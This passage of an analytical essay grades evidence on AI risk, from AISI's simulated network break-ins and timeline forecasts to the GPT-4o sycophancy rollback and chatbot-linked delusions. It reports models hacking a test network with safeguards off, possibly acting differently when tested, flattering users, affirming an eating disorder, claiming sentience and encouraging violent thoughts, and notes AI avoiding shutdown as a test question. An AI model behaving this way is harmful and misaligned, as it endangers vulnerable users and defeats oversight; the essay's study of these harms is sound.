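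Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk at METR, sympathises with both sides. In *Science and speculation*, Cotra (2026) compares science to a court that excludes rumours even when they are true. Strict rules make science slow, but they let people with different assumptions agree on a set of facts. Cotra thinks looser rules would be more likely to lead to vaccine bans than to good AI regulation. She was therefore more sympathetic to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that estimates of extinction risk were too unreliable for policy than most people who share her fears were. Yet she also thinks the strict rules have "a serious chance of getting us killed" because AI changes faster than researchers can study it.

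Her historical example is Svante Arrhenius, who estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide would warm the Earth, some eighty years before scientists broadly agreed. Excessive caution was not the only reason for the delay, since Arrhenius expected the warming to be slow and mostly welcome, and nobody measured the steady rise of carbon dioxide in the air until the late 1950s. Her more recent example is stronger. In a 2025 experiment, METR randomly allowed or forbade programmers to use AI on each task, and found that the tools of early 2025 slowed them down. When METR tried to repeat this with newer tools, participants dropped out or changed their tasks because they did not want to work without AI. The programmers who benefit most from AI are presumably the most likely to leave, so the results would tend to understate the benefit.

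Cotra still hopes that scientists can agree in time to support serious technical standards, and that AI's own speed will help them agree sooner. This seems plausible for questions like the lattice results, where specialists needed two weeks, but less plausible for graduates' careers, which take years to unfold however fast the models improve. A consensus on whether people can control superhuman AI might need evidence from systems that would already be dangerous to build.

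### Precaution and its costs

Supporters of precaution would not wait for consensus. The precautionary principle, which has been part of EU environmental law since the Maastricht Treaty, allows governments to act on a plausible danger before anyone has proved it. Amodio adds that anyone who wants to go ahead with an activity must show that it is safe. In 2020 the European Parliament called for precaution with AI, but Amodio reads only the AI Act's outright bans as explicitly precautionary.

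Rudner's argument about the consequences of mistakes clearly justifies precaution when missing a disaster would be far worse than a false alarm. But false alarms can also do harm. By Waymo's figures, there would have been about 841 more crashes with injuries if cities had kept its cars off the road until the company proved them safe, and average human drivers had covered the same miles. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has objected more generally that most decisions carry risks on both sides, so a strict rule against taking risks forbids every option, including doing nothing.

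A milder version of precaution avoids this. Amodio quotes the policy researcher Andy Stirling, who writes that precaution "does not automatically entail bans" and calls for a careful comparison of the alternatives. Some measures are worth taking on almost any view of the future. For example, replacing vulnerable encryption helps whether the attacker has a quantum computer, an AI model or both, and people do not have to agree first on how likely each is. By contrast, the value of pausing frontier AI development depends heavily on whether the danger is real.

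### Enough evidence for which decision

Whether there is "enough evidence on AI" depends on what the evidence is for, so a quality standard improves this dispute by tying the amount required to the use. A rule that makes driverless-car companies report their mileage needs only a reasonable suspicion that the figure matters, but a ban on the cars would need strong evidence of harm, and the existing evidence suggests the opposite.

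Grading the evidence also shows where more research would help. The sandbox figure for Mythos 5.2 would score well for method, since researchers counted behaviour in controlled trials. It would score poorly as a proxy, because the model may behave differently when it suspects a test than it does in use. It would also score poorly for validation until someone compares it with independent observations of the model in use. Running the same test another thousand times would shrink the error bar but would not fix either weakness.

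The standard applies to reassuring forecasts as well as alarming ones. Narayanan and Kapoor base their expectation of slow change partly on electricity and earlier computers, which may be poor proxies for AI. Their forecast for the coming decades has had no more validation than the forecasts of catastrophe they reject. A regulator who demands a high grade of evidence from one side should demand it from the other, because poor evidence of danger is not evidence of safety.

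Grades cannot set the threshold for action. Two people who agree that the case that AI poses a loss-of-control risk deserves 0.2 out of 1 can still disagree about a pause if they weigh the harm of pausing unnecessarily against the harm of failing to pause differently. The grades also do not determine which side has the burden of proof when the evidence is weak on both sides, and Funtowicz and Ravetz offered no rule for deciding that.

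## 2022 to 2026: grading the numbers given for AI risk

AI risk estimates usually reach the public as bare figures, much as Rasmussen's one in five billion did. In late 2026 a reader might have read that a model had broken into a company network in every attempt, that AI had roughly even odds of surpassing all human experts before 2028, and that specialists saw a 3 per cent chance of AI killing everyone this century. The break-in result came from an experiment on a simulated network, the forecast about experts from a mix of modelling and judgment, and the extinction figure from asking specialists. Funtowicz and Ravetz designed NUSAP for comparing numbers as different as these, but published uses of it on AI are hard to find.

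### Twelve break-ins out of twelve

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests AI models on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model must break into without human help. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company that does sensitive research. Security specialists reviewed the design, and *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says that AISI did not deliberately build in a way to enter the network. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 attempts that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

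The headline of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, refers to the fastest run, which cost about $50. The article gives medians of 15.4 hours and $168, so anyone who takes the headline as typical underestimates the time by a factor of about three.

Twelve successes out of twelve don't prove that the model always succeeds. If its true success rate is $p$, it will succeed 12 times in a row with probability $p^{12}$, and

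$$0.78^{12} \approx 0.05 .$$

A rate much below 78 per cent would therefore make the result surprising, and 78 to 100 per cent is a reasonable spread.

More attempts would narrow that spread, but the larger doubt is how closely Zero Energy resembles a real company. AISI switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, and nobody was watching the network for intruders. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. The network was also smaller than most, with no cloud systems or real users. This could make an attack easier, or it could make one harder because a small network offers fewer ways in. AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", which is fair for what the models can do on this network, but they might not do as well against a company whose security staff were fighting back.

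### A forecast built on one company's benchmarks

On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its AI timelines. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028, provided nobody deliberately slowed development. The group's most important evidence was a report published five days earlier by the testing organisation METR, whose staff had spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic.

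The argument from METR's report to the forecast has several steps. METR began with an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. It estimated that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable choices in the analysis gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR then guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Together these imply that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of about

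$$1 + 0.8 \times (1.9 - 1) \approx 1.7,$$

which is the figure Lifland and colleagues use. With 1.4 in place of 1.9 it would be 1.3.

Lifland and colleagues then used their own model of AI progress. In August, even its most aggressive version had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. They kept the model but discarded the simulated futures that did not match METR's estimate. In the remaining futures, the median arrival date for an AI able to replace a company's best human researchers was February 2027.

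Discarding futures in this way treats METR's estimate as a fact. Suppose instead that a study like METR's is four times as likely to report so large a speed-up when it is real as when it is not. Odds of 4 to 96 that the speed-up is real then become 16 to 96, a probability of only 14 per cent. So METR was probably mistaken, unless the model failed badly, in which case it is a poor guide to 2027. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong with the model but reached no firm conclusion. They also tried simpler extrapolations, which put the arrival of the AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. But at least two of these use employees' own reports of how much AI helps them, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

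Those reports are weak evidence. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes them as informal polls in which Anthropic's staff chose an emoji to show how much faster AI made their work, with answers as high as twelvefold. Tadepalli had earlier used a sevenfold speed-up, then worked out that if that were true, Anthropic would rather lose 98 per cent of its researchers than its best models. OpenAI had asked its researchers about similar trade-offs, and by the same reasoning their answers implied a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. Tadepalli also thinks Anthropic probably gave its researchers much more computing power for experiments, in which case part of the acceleration did not come from AI.

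His best objection is to the last step, from an AI that surpasses AI researchers to one that surpasses experts at nearly everything. An AI might be excellent at improving benchmark scores and still lack the data to learn surgery or diplomacy. METR studied AI research at one company, so its evidence has no bearing on whether the last step is easy.

Other people drew more cautious conclusions from the same report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. His figure for AI that surpasses all experts by then can't be higher, because such an AI would surpass researchers too.

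### The extinction tournament

The best-known extinction probabilities come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT's release. The 169 participants included 89 superforecasters, people with exceptional records at predicting political and economic events a few months ahead. Most of the others specialized in particular dangers. Participants made forecasts alone, then joined teams, exchanged arguments and revised their figures.

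The median superforecaster gave a 0.38 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI specialist gave 3 per cent. The organisers defined extinction as a world population below 5,000. Participants argued for months, with prizes for persuading others, but the gap hardly narrowed.

The organisers could not wait until 2100 to pay forecasters for being right about extinction, and if it happened nobody would be left to pay. For the distant questions, they therefore rewarded participants for predicting what other participants would answer. This gives people a reason to think carefully, but it does not reward them for being right about the future.

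The organisers also found that such figures depend heavily on how the question is asked. When asked for a percentage, members of the public typically put the chance of extinction at a few per cent, but when asked for odds and shown examples of rare events, they typically put it below one in ten million. The tournament's participants had much more practice with small probabilities, but the experiment shows how easily answers shift when respondents have nothing to compare them with.

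### How forecasters have done on AI

By 2025 some of the tournament's short-term questions could be scored, and the institute found that both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6 per cent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The institute found no clear relation between participants' accuracy on these short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk.

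Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had scored 94 per cent by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd wrote in October 2026 that AI seemed to have solved one the month before, though formal validation could take several years.

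Todd chose the questions and scored his own forecasts, but the large misses would be hard to mark generously. Forecasters have underestimated how quickly AI's abilities would improve. Most expected little effect on total output or employment by now, however, and Todd thinks they were right.

The AI Futures Project has a better record than most at predicting AI ability. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had moved at about 65 per cent of the pace in their AI 2027 scenario, and later raised this to about 75 per cent. The scenario had the leading company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. The group graded its own predictions, but they were specific enough to grade.

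Its dates have been much less stable. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, three months after the previous forecast. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their original method had "huge weaknesses", including the curve that titotal had criticised in its predecessor. Forecasters should change their minds on new evidence, but if a central estimate can move by more than a year in one quarter, readers should allow for at least another move of that size.

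AISI also underestimated how quickly AI would progress. Zero Energy took five months to build and lasted for one round of tests. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, admitted that the institute had expected it to last much longer.

### One matrix for three kinds of number

The Dutch pedigree matrix needs some changes for AI. Its column for theoretical understanding is of little use, because nobody has a good theory of what the next model will be able to do and almost every estimate would score low. A column for access is more useful, since companies hold so much of the evidence:

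| Score | Proxy | Evidence | Method | Validation | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | The event itself, in normal conditions | Many direct observations | Established, with known error rates | Compared with outcomes | Outsiders have repeated the work |
| 3 | Close imitation of the event | Controlled trials | Accepted in the field | Compared with an independent measurement of nearly the same thing | Data or full reasoning public |
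| 2 | Related ability in artificial conditions | Limited data extended by a model | Structured but disputed | Compared with a looser or less independent measurement | Method and results public |
| 1 | Indirect sign | Opinions or self-reports | New and largely untested | Weak and indirect | Key evidence withheld |
| 0 | No clear link | Speculation | None visible | None | Only the figure public |

A number's quality depends on its use, so each estimate needs a stated purpose before anyone can score it. For the break-ins, the purpose here is to judge the danger to real companies. The other two estimates are supposed to inform policy on frontier AI. In full NUSAP form they become:

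| Estimate | Numeral | Unit | Spread | Assessment | Pedigree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-ins by GPT-6.2 Astra | 100 | % of attempts on Zero Energy, with safeguards off and no defenders | 78 to 100 | 0.60 | {2,3,3,2,2} |
| AI surpassing top experts | 50 | % chance before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown | 35 to 65 | 0.30 | {1,2,1,1,1} |
| Extinction caused by AI | 1 | % chance by 2100, as judged in 2022 | 0.4 to 3 | 0.35 | {1,1,2,0,3} |

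The scores are an illustration of the method. No panel agreed on them, and a reader who knows the evidence could defend others.

The break-in result scores 3 for evidence and method because AISI ran repeated trials under controlled conditions. It scores 2 for proxy because the test had no defenders and gave the model a head start. It also scores 2 for validation. OpenAI had separately placed the model in its top category of cyber risk, which supports the result, but that category covers much more than one network. AISI published a technical report, but outsiders don't have the network or the unrestricted model.

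The forecast scores 1 for proxy because benchmark progress at one company is a distant sign of AI surpassing surgeons and diplomats. It scores 2 for evidence because METR had real data. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned of possible errors in the modelling, so the method scores 1. Validation scores 1 because the group has a fair record on benchmarks. Access also scores 1 because METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

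The extinction figure records opinions, so it scores 1 for both proxy and evidence. It scores 2 for method because the organisers elicited those opinions carefully, and 3 for access because they published participants' reasoning at great length. It scores 0 for validation because participants' accuracy on nearer-term questions had no clear relation to their extinction estimates.

The numerals for the two forecasts could also mislead. Lifland and colleagues gave a range, and 50 is its midpoint. The 1 per cent for extinction is the geometric mean of the two groups' medians and represents neither group's opinion. NUSAP has no category for disagreement between groups, so a reader of the extinction row could mistake a lasting disagreement for ordinary imprecision around a central value.

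With five criteria, changing one score by one step moves the grade by 1/20, or 0.05. Suppose another scorer gave the forecast 2 for method, because several approaches roughly agreed, and 2 for validation, because *AI 2027* had done better than most forecasts. The forecast's total would rise from 6 to 8 and its grade from 0.30 to 0.40, above the extinction figure's grade. Taking two points off the break-ins would lower their grade to 0.50, still clearly the highest.

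The order of the two forecasts means nothing, but the lead of the measured result, on break-ins, is fairly safe. The extinction forecast scored higher than the forecast about experts only because its organisers published so much, and publishing the reasons for a forecast doesn't stop it being a guess. Without the access column, the grades would be 0.63 for the break-ins, 0.31 for the forecast about experts and 0.25 for extinction.

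The grade also depends on what the result is used for. If a buyer only wanted to know which of OpenAI's models does best on Zero Energy, the proxy score for the break-ins would be 4 and the grade 0.70, even though the experiment would be the same.

### The case against extinction probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in July 2024 that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. They considered three ways of estimating a probability and rejected each for this purpose.

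An inductive estimate counts past cases, as an insurer does with car crashes. It needs a reference class, a set of earlier events similar enough to the one in question. As far as anyone knows, no species has built a machine more capable than itself. Animal extinctions and conquests of one human society by another differ from AI in ways that could completely change the estimate.

A deductive estimate comes from a theory. Astronomers can calculate the path of an asteroid that has never hit anything, because the same laws of motion apply to all asteroids. No theory of that kind connects the design of an AI to what governments, companies and the AI itself would do.

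That leaves subjective estimates, which report how likely something seems to a person. These can be useful when forecasters have a track record. When weather forecasters say "70 per cent", they are right about 70 per cent of the time, and superforecasters have been similarly accurate about politics. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that accuracy about common events doesn't show that a forecaster can predict very rare ones, partly because mistakes about tiny probabilities barely affect a forecaster's score.

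The arithmetic supports them. A common scoring rule, the Brier score, takes the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome. On average, someone who forecasts $q$ when the true probability is $p$ pays an extra penalty of $(q-p)^2$. Compare two errors:

| True probability | Forecast | Extra penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 0.01 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 0.0001 |

Under the Brier score, a forecaster who gives a 1-in-10,000 danger a probability of 1 in 100 receives about a hundredth of the expected penalty for saying 60% when the true probability is 50%. Someone could therefore score very well on hundreds of questions and still be unable to tell these two small probabilities apart, which is the distinction that matters for AI risk. A logarithmic rule penalizes forecasters much more for giving a rare event too low a probability, but only if the event happens.

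Narayanan and Kapoor also made the political argument that a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they could accept. They argued that a stranger's hunch is not such a reason, although someone may bet their own money on a hunch.

### What silence hides

Defenders of numerical estimates usually reply that people who refuse to give a number still make the judgment, only less visibly. In 1951 American intelligence analysts warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. They thought that agreeing on this phrase meant they agreed about the danger. When Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimate, later asked them what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

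Decisions also imply probabilities. By the inductive-risk formula, a government that regards a missed catastrophe as 999 times as bad as a needless pause should pause if the probability of catastrophe exceeds one in a thousand. If it doesn't pause, it is acting as though the probability were no higher than that, even if its ministers insist that nobody can know. Declining to name a probability doesn't justify the decision, though other reasons might, such as doubts that a pause would work.

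This reply shows that a judgment is unavoidable, but not that writing it as "3 per cent" improves it. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly point out that people repeat the figure more widely than its caveats, as happened within a day with the five-hour headline about Zero Energy. Giving the number with its grade is the best available answer to both sides, because it shows both the judgment and its weakness. But this works only if newspapers and ministers repeat the grade, and the IPCC's experience suggests that they often won't.

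The political argument is stronger against a ban on developing a technology than against a duty to report accidents, because a government can justify the duty by pointing to the accidents.

### Confidence grades in AI reports

Official assessments of AI have been slow to adopt such grades. The International AI Safety Report describes disputes and missing evidence mostly in prose, without a scale like the IPCC's for likelihood and confidence. Prose can explain exactly what is in doubt, but readers can't easily compare the support for findings in different chapters.

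Some quantitative models provide more detail. In December 2025 SaferAI, a French research organisation, published nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Each divides an attack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, their chance of success and the damage. Human experts and language models simulating experts supplied probability distributions for these inputs, which a computer sampled thousands of times. The procedure resembles the Dutch study of paint, but it expresses uncertainty mainly as spread. A simulated expert and a security specialist with twenty years' experience might supply equally wide distributions, and a pedigree score could distinguish between the two sources.

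METR came closer to providing a pedigree, though it didn't use the word. Its report includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and it describes its central estimate as highly uncertain. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) mentions the disabled safeguards in its opening paragraphs. A reader could work out some of a pedigree from either report, but neither provides a grade that could appear beside the number in a headline.

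### What a low grade implies

A grade of 0.35 means that the extinction figure is unreliable, not that the risk is small. The true probability, so far as there is one, might be ten times higher than the specialists' 3 per cent or a thousand times lower. The superforecasters' 0.38 per cent has nearly the same pedigree, so anyone who dismisses the specialists' figure as guesswork has to dismiss the lower one as well. Rasmussen's calculation also had a weak pedigree, and its critics suspected that the danger was larger than he had calculated.

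With a world population of about eight billion, a 0.38 per cent risk of extinction corresponds to 30 million expected deaths, and a 3 per cent risk to 240 million. Either figure would outweigh almost any other item in a government's budget. But under the rule of Costanza and colleagues, a product takes the lowest grade among its factors, so both death figures are graded as low as the guessed probabilities used to calculate them, however exact the population count.

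A better use of such a figure is to test whether a decision depends on it. If a measure is worthwhile at 3 per cent but not at 0.38 per cent, both its supporters and its opponents need a better estimate than anyone has.

The separate scores also show what would improve each number. AISI intends to test attacks from outside the network separately from those that start with an existing foothold, which would remove the doubt about the head start, and it could hire people to defend the network. Lifland and colleagues most need evidence on the step from superhuman AI research to superhuman ability in everything else. The extinction figure is the hardest to improve. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, and asked them to find questions, answerable by 2030, that would change their minds. The worried group's median for an existential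 catastrophe by 2100 was 20 per cent and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent. The best question they found was whether independent testers would see AI become able to copy itself and avoid being shut down, but even that was expected to close only a small part of the gap.

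## 2023 to 2026: users and the public as reviewers of AI

Professional testers, researchers and forecasters produced all three of those estimates. Ordinary users have a different kind of evidence, and in April 2025 theirs was better than the developer's.

### The update that flattered its users

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an updated version of GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version praised almost anything. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* includes a test in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations to celebrate feeling hungry and dizzy, and ChatGPT supplied them.

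In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained what had gone wrong. Sycophancy is the habit of agreeing with users and flattering them. In training, a model learns to produce the kinds of answers that earn high scores. For this update, OpenAI added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like answers that agree with them, so the new score probably encouraged flattery and weakened the influence of the main score, which had kept flattery in check.

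Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual tests, had experienced staff talk to the model and tried it on a small number of users. The test results looked good and the trial users liked the new version, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some of the staff said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the favourable results and released it.

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began to restore the old version. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread complaints before the withdrawal. OpenAI lists user feedback among the signals it watched that weekend, so the complaints evidently influenced its decision, though it doesn't say how much. The programmer Simon Willison had called the company's first explanation "relatively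 thin", but in Willison (2025) he welcomed the fuller one that followed three days later.

Users therefore helped cause the fault as well as find it. A thumbs-up shows only that someone liked an answer, so it is a poor measure of the answer's quality. In a written complaint, a user describes what the chatbot did, and someone else can check that description. Before the release, OpenAI had collected many ratings like this but few written descriptions. It has since promised to test for sycophancy, let doubts like those of its staff block a release, and let volunteers try some updates early.

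A small trial can also miss serious harm simply because it is rare. Suppose an update seriously harms one user in 100,000. A trial with 10,000 people would probably include no such case, since

$$0.99999^{10{,}000} \approx 0.90 .$$

But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and 5,000 of them would be harmed.

### Collecting reports of delusion

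After weeks of conversation with a chatbot, some people have come to believe that they have made a great discovery or that the machine is conscious. Allan Brooks, a Canadian, began by asking ChatGPT about pi. He told The National, in *AI users are reporting spirals into paranoia, delusion and psychosis* (2025), that he repeatedly asked it for "reality checks" and it kept confirming his ideas. He eventually warned the US National Security Agency about a threat that did not exist.

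The best-known collection of such reports belongs to the Human Line Project. Etienne Brisson, a 25-year-old from Quebec, founded it in 2025 after someone close to him spent weeks in hospital following long conversations with ChatGPT. He told The Logic that when he asked others for their experiences, he got ten replies in the first week, six of which described hospital stays or deaths. The project's support group had around 200 members in January 2026, according to Michigan Public (2026). By May the project had collected 414 cases from 31 countries, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Cases of 'AI-Induced Delusions' Spreading*, which relays a BBC investigation. The BBC itself had confirmed 14 cases of people who reported delusions after using AI, some of them members of the group.

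The figure of 414 shows that the problem extends beyond one country or a handful of people, but not how common it is. People hear of the group through news stories, so the count rises with publicity. Nobody knows how many of the 414 would have fallen ill anyway. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 of its 800 million users at the time. That estimate also doesn't separate illness the chatbot caused from illness with other causes.

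Doctors' reports add a diagnosis. Østergaard (2026), in *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference*, describes a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness. After using ChatGPT intensely for eight weeks, he believed he had found a way to predict the stock market and protect Europe from American tariffs. Seven months after leaving hospital, he was well and working full time. The lack of earlier illness makes the chatbot a more plausible cause, but mania often first appears in early adulthood, and a single case can't rule out coincidence.

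The group's most valuable contribution has been its members' chat logs, which unlike memories don't change with retelling. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied 391,562 messages from 19 users, many of whom came from the group. They drew up 28 descriptions of what a message might contain, such as a chatbot's claim to have feelings, and had an AI model label every message. Chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21 per cent of their messages. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases. (One passage of the paper gives 17 per cent, apparently a slip, since that is the share of cases in which the chatbot discouraged violence.)

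The labels are rough. The model marked 133 messages as expressing violent thoughts, but the researchers read them all and agreed about only 82. They had no comparable way to find most of the messages it had missed. A more basic limitation is that they had no logs from heavy users who came to no harm, whereas the Massachusetts researchers who studied leukaemia in Woburn compared each sick child with two others from the town. Without such a comparison, nobody can tell whether flattery and talk of machine consciousness distinguish harmful conversations from harmless ones, and Moore and colleagues say their list can't be used for that.

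Both sides of this dispute have money at stake. Brooks, who helps run the support group, is one of eight plaintiffs suing OpenAI, according to Futurism's *Reality Check*. Moore and colleagues received a gift from OpenAI and free use of OpenAI's and Google's models. They all disclosed these interests. Other researchers could check the logs if participants agreed to share them.

Official registers can be less careful than the volunteers. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects AI incidents from news reports and uses AI to summarise them. One entry, *AI Chatbots Found to Reinforce Delusions and Encourage Harmful Behavior* (2026), classes a study of five chatbots as a case in which a chatbot "directly led to harm". But the patient in that study was a researcher playing a depressed and withdrawn man called Lee, as 404 Media reported. Another entry, *AI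 Chatbot Grok Induces Delusions and Dangerous Behavior in User* (2026), is dated late July, although the BBC had reported the same man's case in May, so a count of entries by month would put the case in the wrong month.

The study made good use of testimony from former users, which showed the researchers what pattern to look for. They built Lee's messages from published cases and consulted psychiatrists who had treated similar patients, then gave every chatbot the same opening. Grok, Gemini and the older GPT-4o often reinforced the delusions, while Claude and the newer GPT-5.2 responded more safely. Others can repeat the test on later models.

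### Panels, polls and company consultations

A deliberative poll, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin developed at Stanford in the 1980s, surveys a cross-section of the public rather than only people who complain. According to *DeliberationBench* (2026), organisers poll a random sample, give its members balanced briefing material, let them talk in small groups and question experts who disagree with one another, then poll them again.

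South Korea's government used the method in 2017 to decide whether to finish two nuclear reactors. The process ended with a three-day meeting of the 471 participants. Support for finishing the reactors rose from 37 to 60 per cent, mainly because undecided people made up their minds, and the government resumed construction.

Exercises on AI have seldom had so clear an effect:

| Exercise | Participants | Preparation | Result |
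|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, rules for a chatbot, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Little; they voted online on one another's proposals | An experimental model trained on the rules |
| Belgium, AI policy in Europe, 2024 | 60 people drawn by lot | Three weekends with experts | Recommendations that bound nobody |
| Taiwan, AI and online fraud, 2024 | About 450 people recruited by text message | Briefing, small groups, experts | Support for tighter rules, and a law that July on checking advertisers |
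| OpenAI, how its models should behave, 2025 | Over 1,000 people in 19 countries | None; they ranked possible answers | Some changes to its published rules |

Taiwan's assembly comes closest to the Korean case, though fake advertisements were already a political embarrassment, so the government might have acted without the assembly. The two company exercises were effectively surveys, because participants hardly discussed anything, and the companies chose the questions. OpenAI asked people how its models should answer, but not whether it should build more powerful ones. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) makes a similar objection to deliberative polls, whose participants choose among options written by others.

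Sveinung Arnesen and colleagues ran a deliberative poll in Norway on whether public bodies should use AI to help place refugees, assign job-seekers to programmes and decide on parole. They included a control group, which few such polls do, and found that participants became more favourable to using AI as they learned more. This shows that briefing affects opinion, but not that the later opinion was better. A briefing that focused on failures might have moved people the other way.

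Some opinions are harder to change through discussion. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes a meeting where vTaiwan, a civic forum, discussed the five statements about AI governance that had most divided respondents to an earlier online survey. Only 30 per cent of participants changed their view on whether the market should deal with AI's effects on industry. That disagreement is largely about values, so more facts may not resolve it.

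Real panels are slow and expensive, so organisers may be tempted to simulate them. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) replayed the Korean poll with AI agents built from real respondents' survey records. The agents reproduced neither the panel's initial opinions nor how they changed.

UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023), a 51-page questionnaire, brings in the public at a different point, when an institution is considering a particular system. The project team first explains what the system is for, whether a simpler tool would do, and how it will consult the people the system affects. The team then works through principles such as fairness, privacy and human oversight, listing possible harms and ways to prevent them. A benefits office might learn from claimants that many of them share a phone, so a system that treats each phone number as one person would get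 their cases wrong.

Institutions in Peru and Paraguay have piloted UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment. Apolitical's *Piloting UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment for public sector AI* reports that the teams wanted shorter modules and less technical language, which suggests that the method may be hard for the public to use even though it is meant to include them. The Paraguayan pilot also exposed gaps between the assessment and the country's own rules. The published record has no information on what any institution changed as a result, so it is too early to say that the method improves decisions.

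### Forty-one votes on data centres

On 3 November 2026 voters in ten American states decided 41 local ballot measures about data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI and other online services. They favoured limits in 40, passing 27 measures that limited or opposed data centres and rejecting 13 that would have allowed or supported them (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures*). Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) quotes a CNBC report that wrongly describes all 41 measures as restrictions on construction.

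In a binding vote, residents of Wilmington, Ohio, refused to rezone four areas of land for industry. Nine other measures, most of them in Illinois, were non-binding and only expressed voters' preferences. Betz (2026) reports in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* that voters' main concerns across the country were electricity bills, land use and local control.

Neither kind of vote is a way to check evidence. Whether a data centre will raise a household's electricity bill depends on things such as who pays for the new power lines, not on how many voters believe it will. Many voters may have looked into this carefully, but the result doesn't show their reasons. It shows that they don't want the building, and they are entitled to that opinion without any expertise.

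Residents of Memphis, Tennessee, provide a better example of checking. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, traces national opposition to data centres partly to Memphis groups that challenged pollution from a data centre run by Elon Musk's company xAI. In 2025 the city's mayor said only 15 of the site's 35 gas turbines were running. An environmental law group working with residents flew over with a thermal camera and found 33 giving off heat. As in Woburn, residents had reason to doubt an official assurance but needed an instrument to disprove it.

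A ballot measure can still set the terms on which others examine evidence. Grove City, Ohio, now requires a public vote on any development that would exceed 50 acres of land, 20 megawatts of power or 500,000 gallons of water a day. Voters set these limits, and engineers have to work out whether a project exceeds them. Voters can also reject scrutiny, as they did in Harwood, North Dakota, when they voted down a measure that would have required a review of certain developments. It was the only measure whose result went against the opponents.

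### Present harms and future systems

Users are the best witnesses to what AI does to them now. They noticed the flattery within days, and without their chat logs researchers would know much less about chatbot delusions. They are less reliable on how often a harm occurs or what caused it. Answering those questions better would require comparison groups and often company records.

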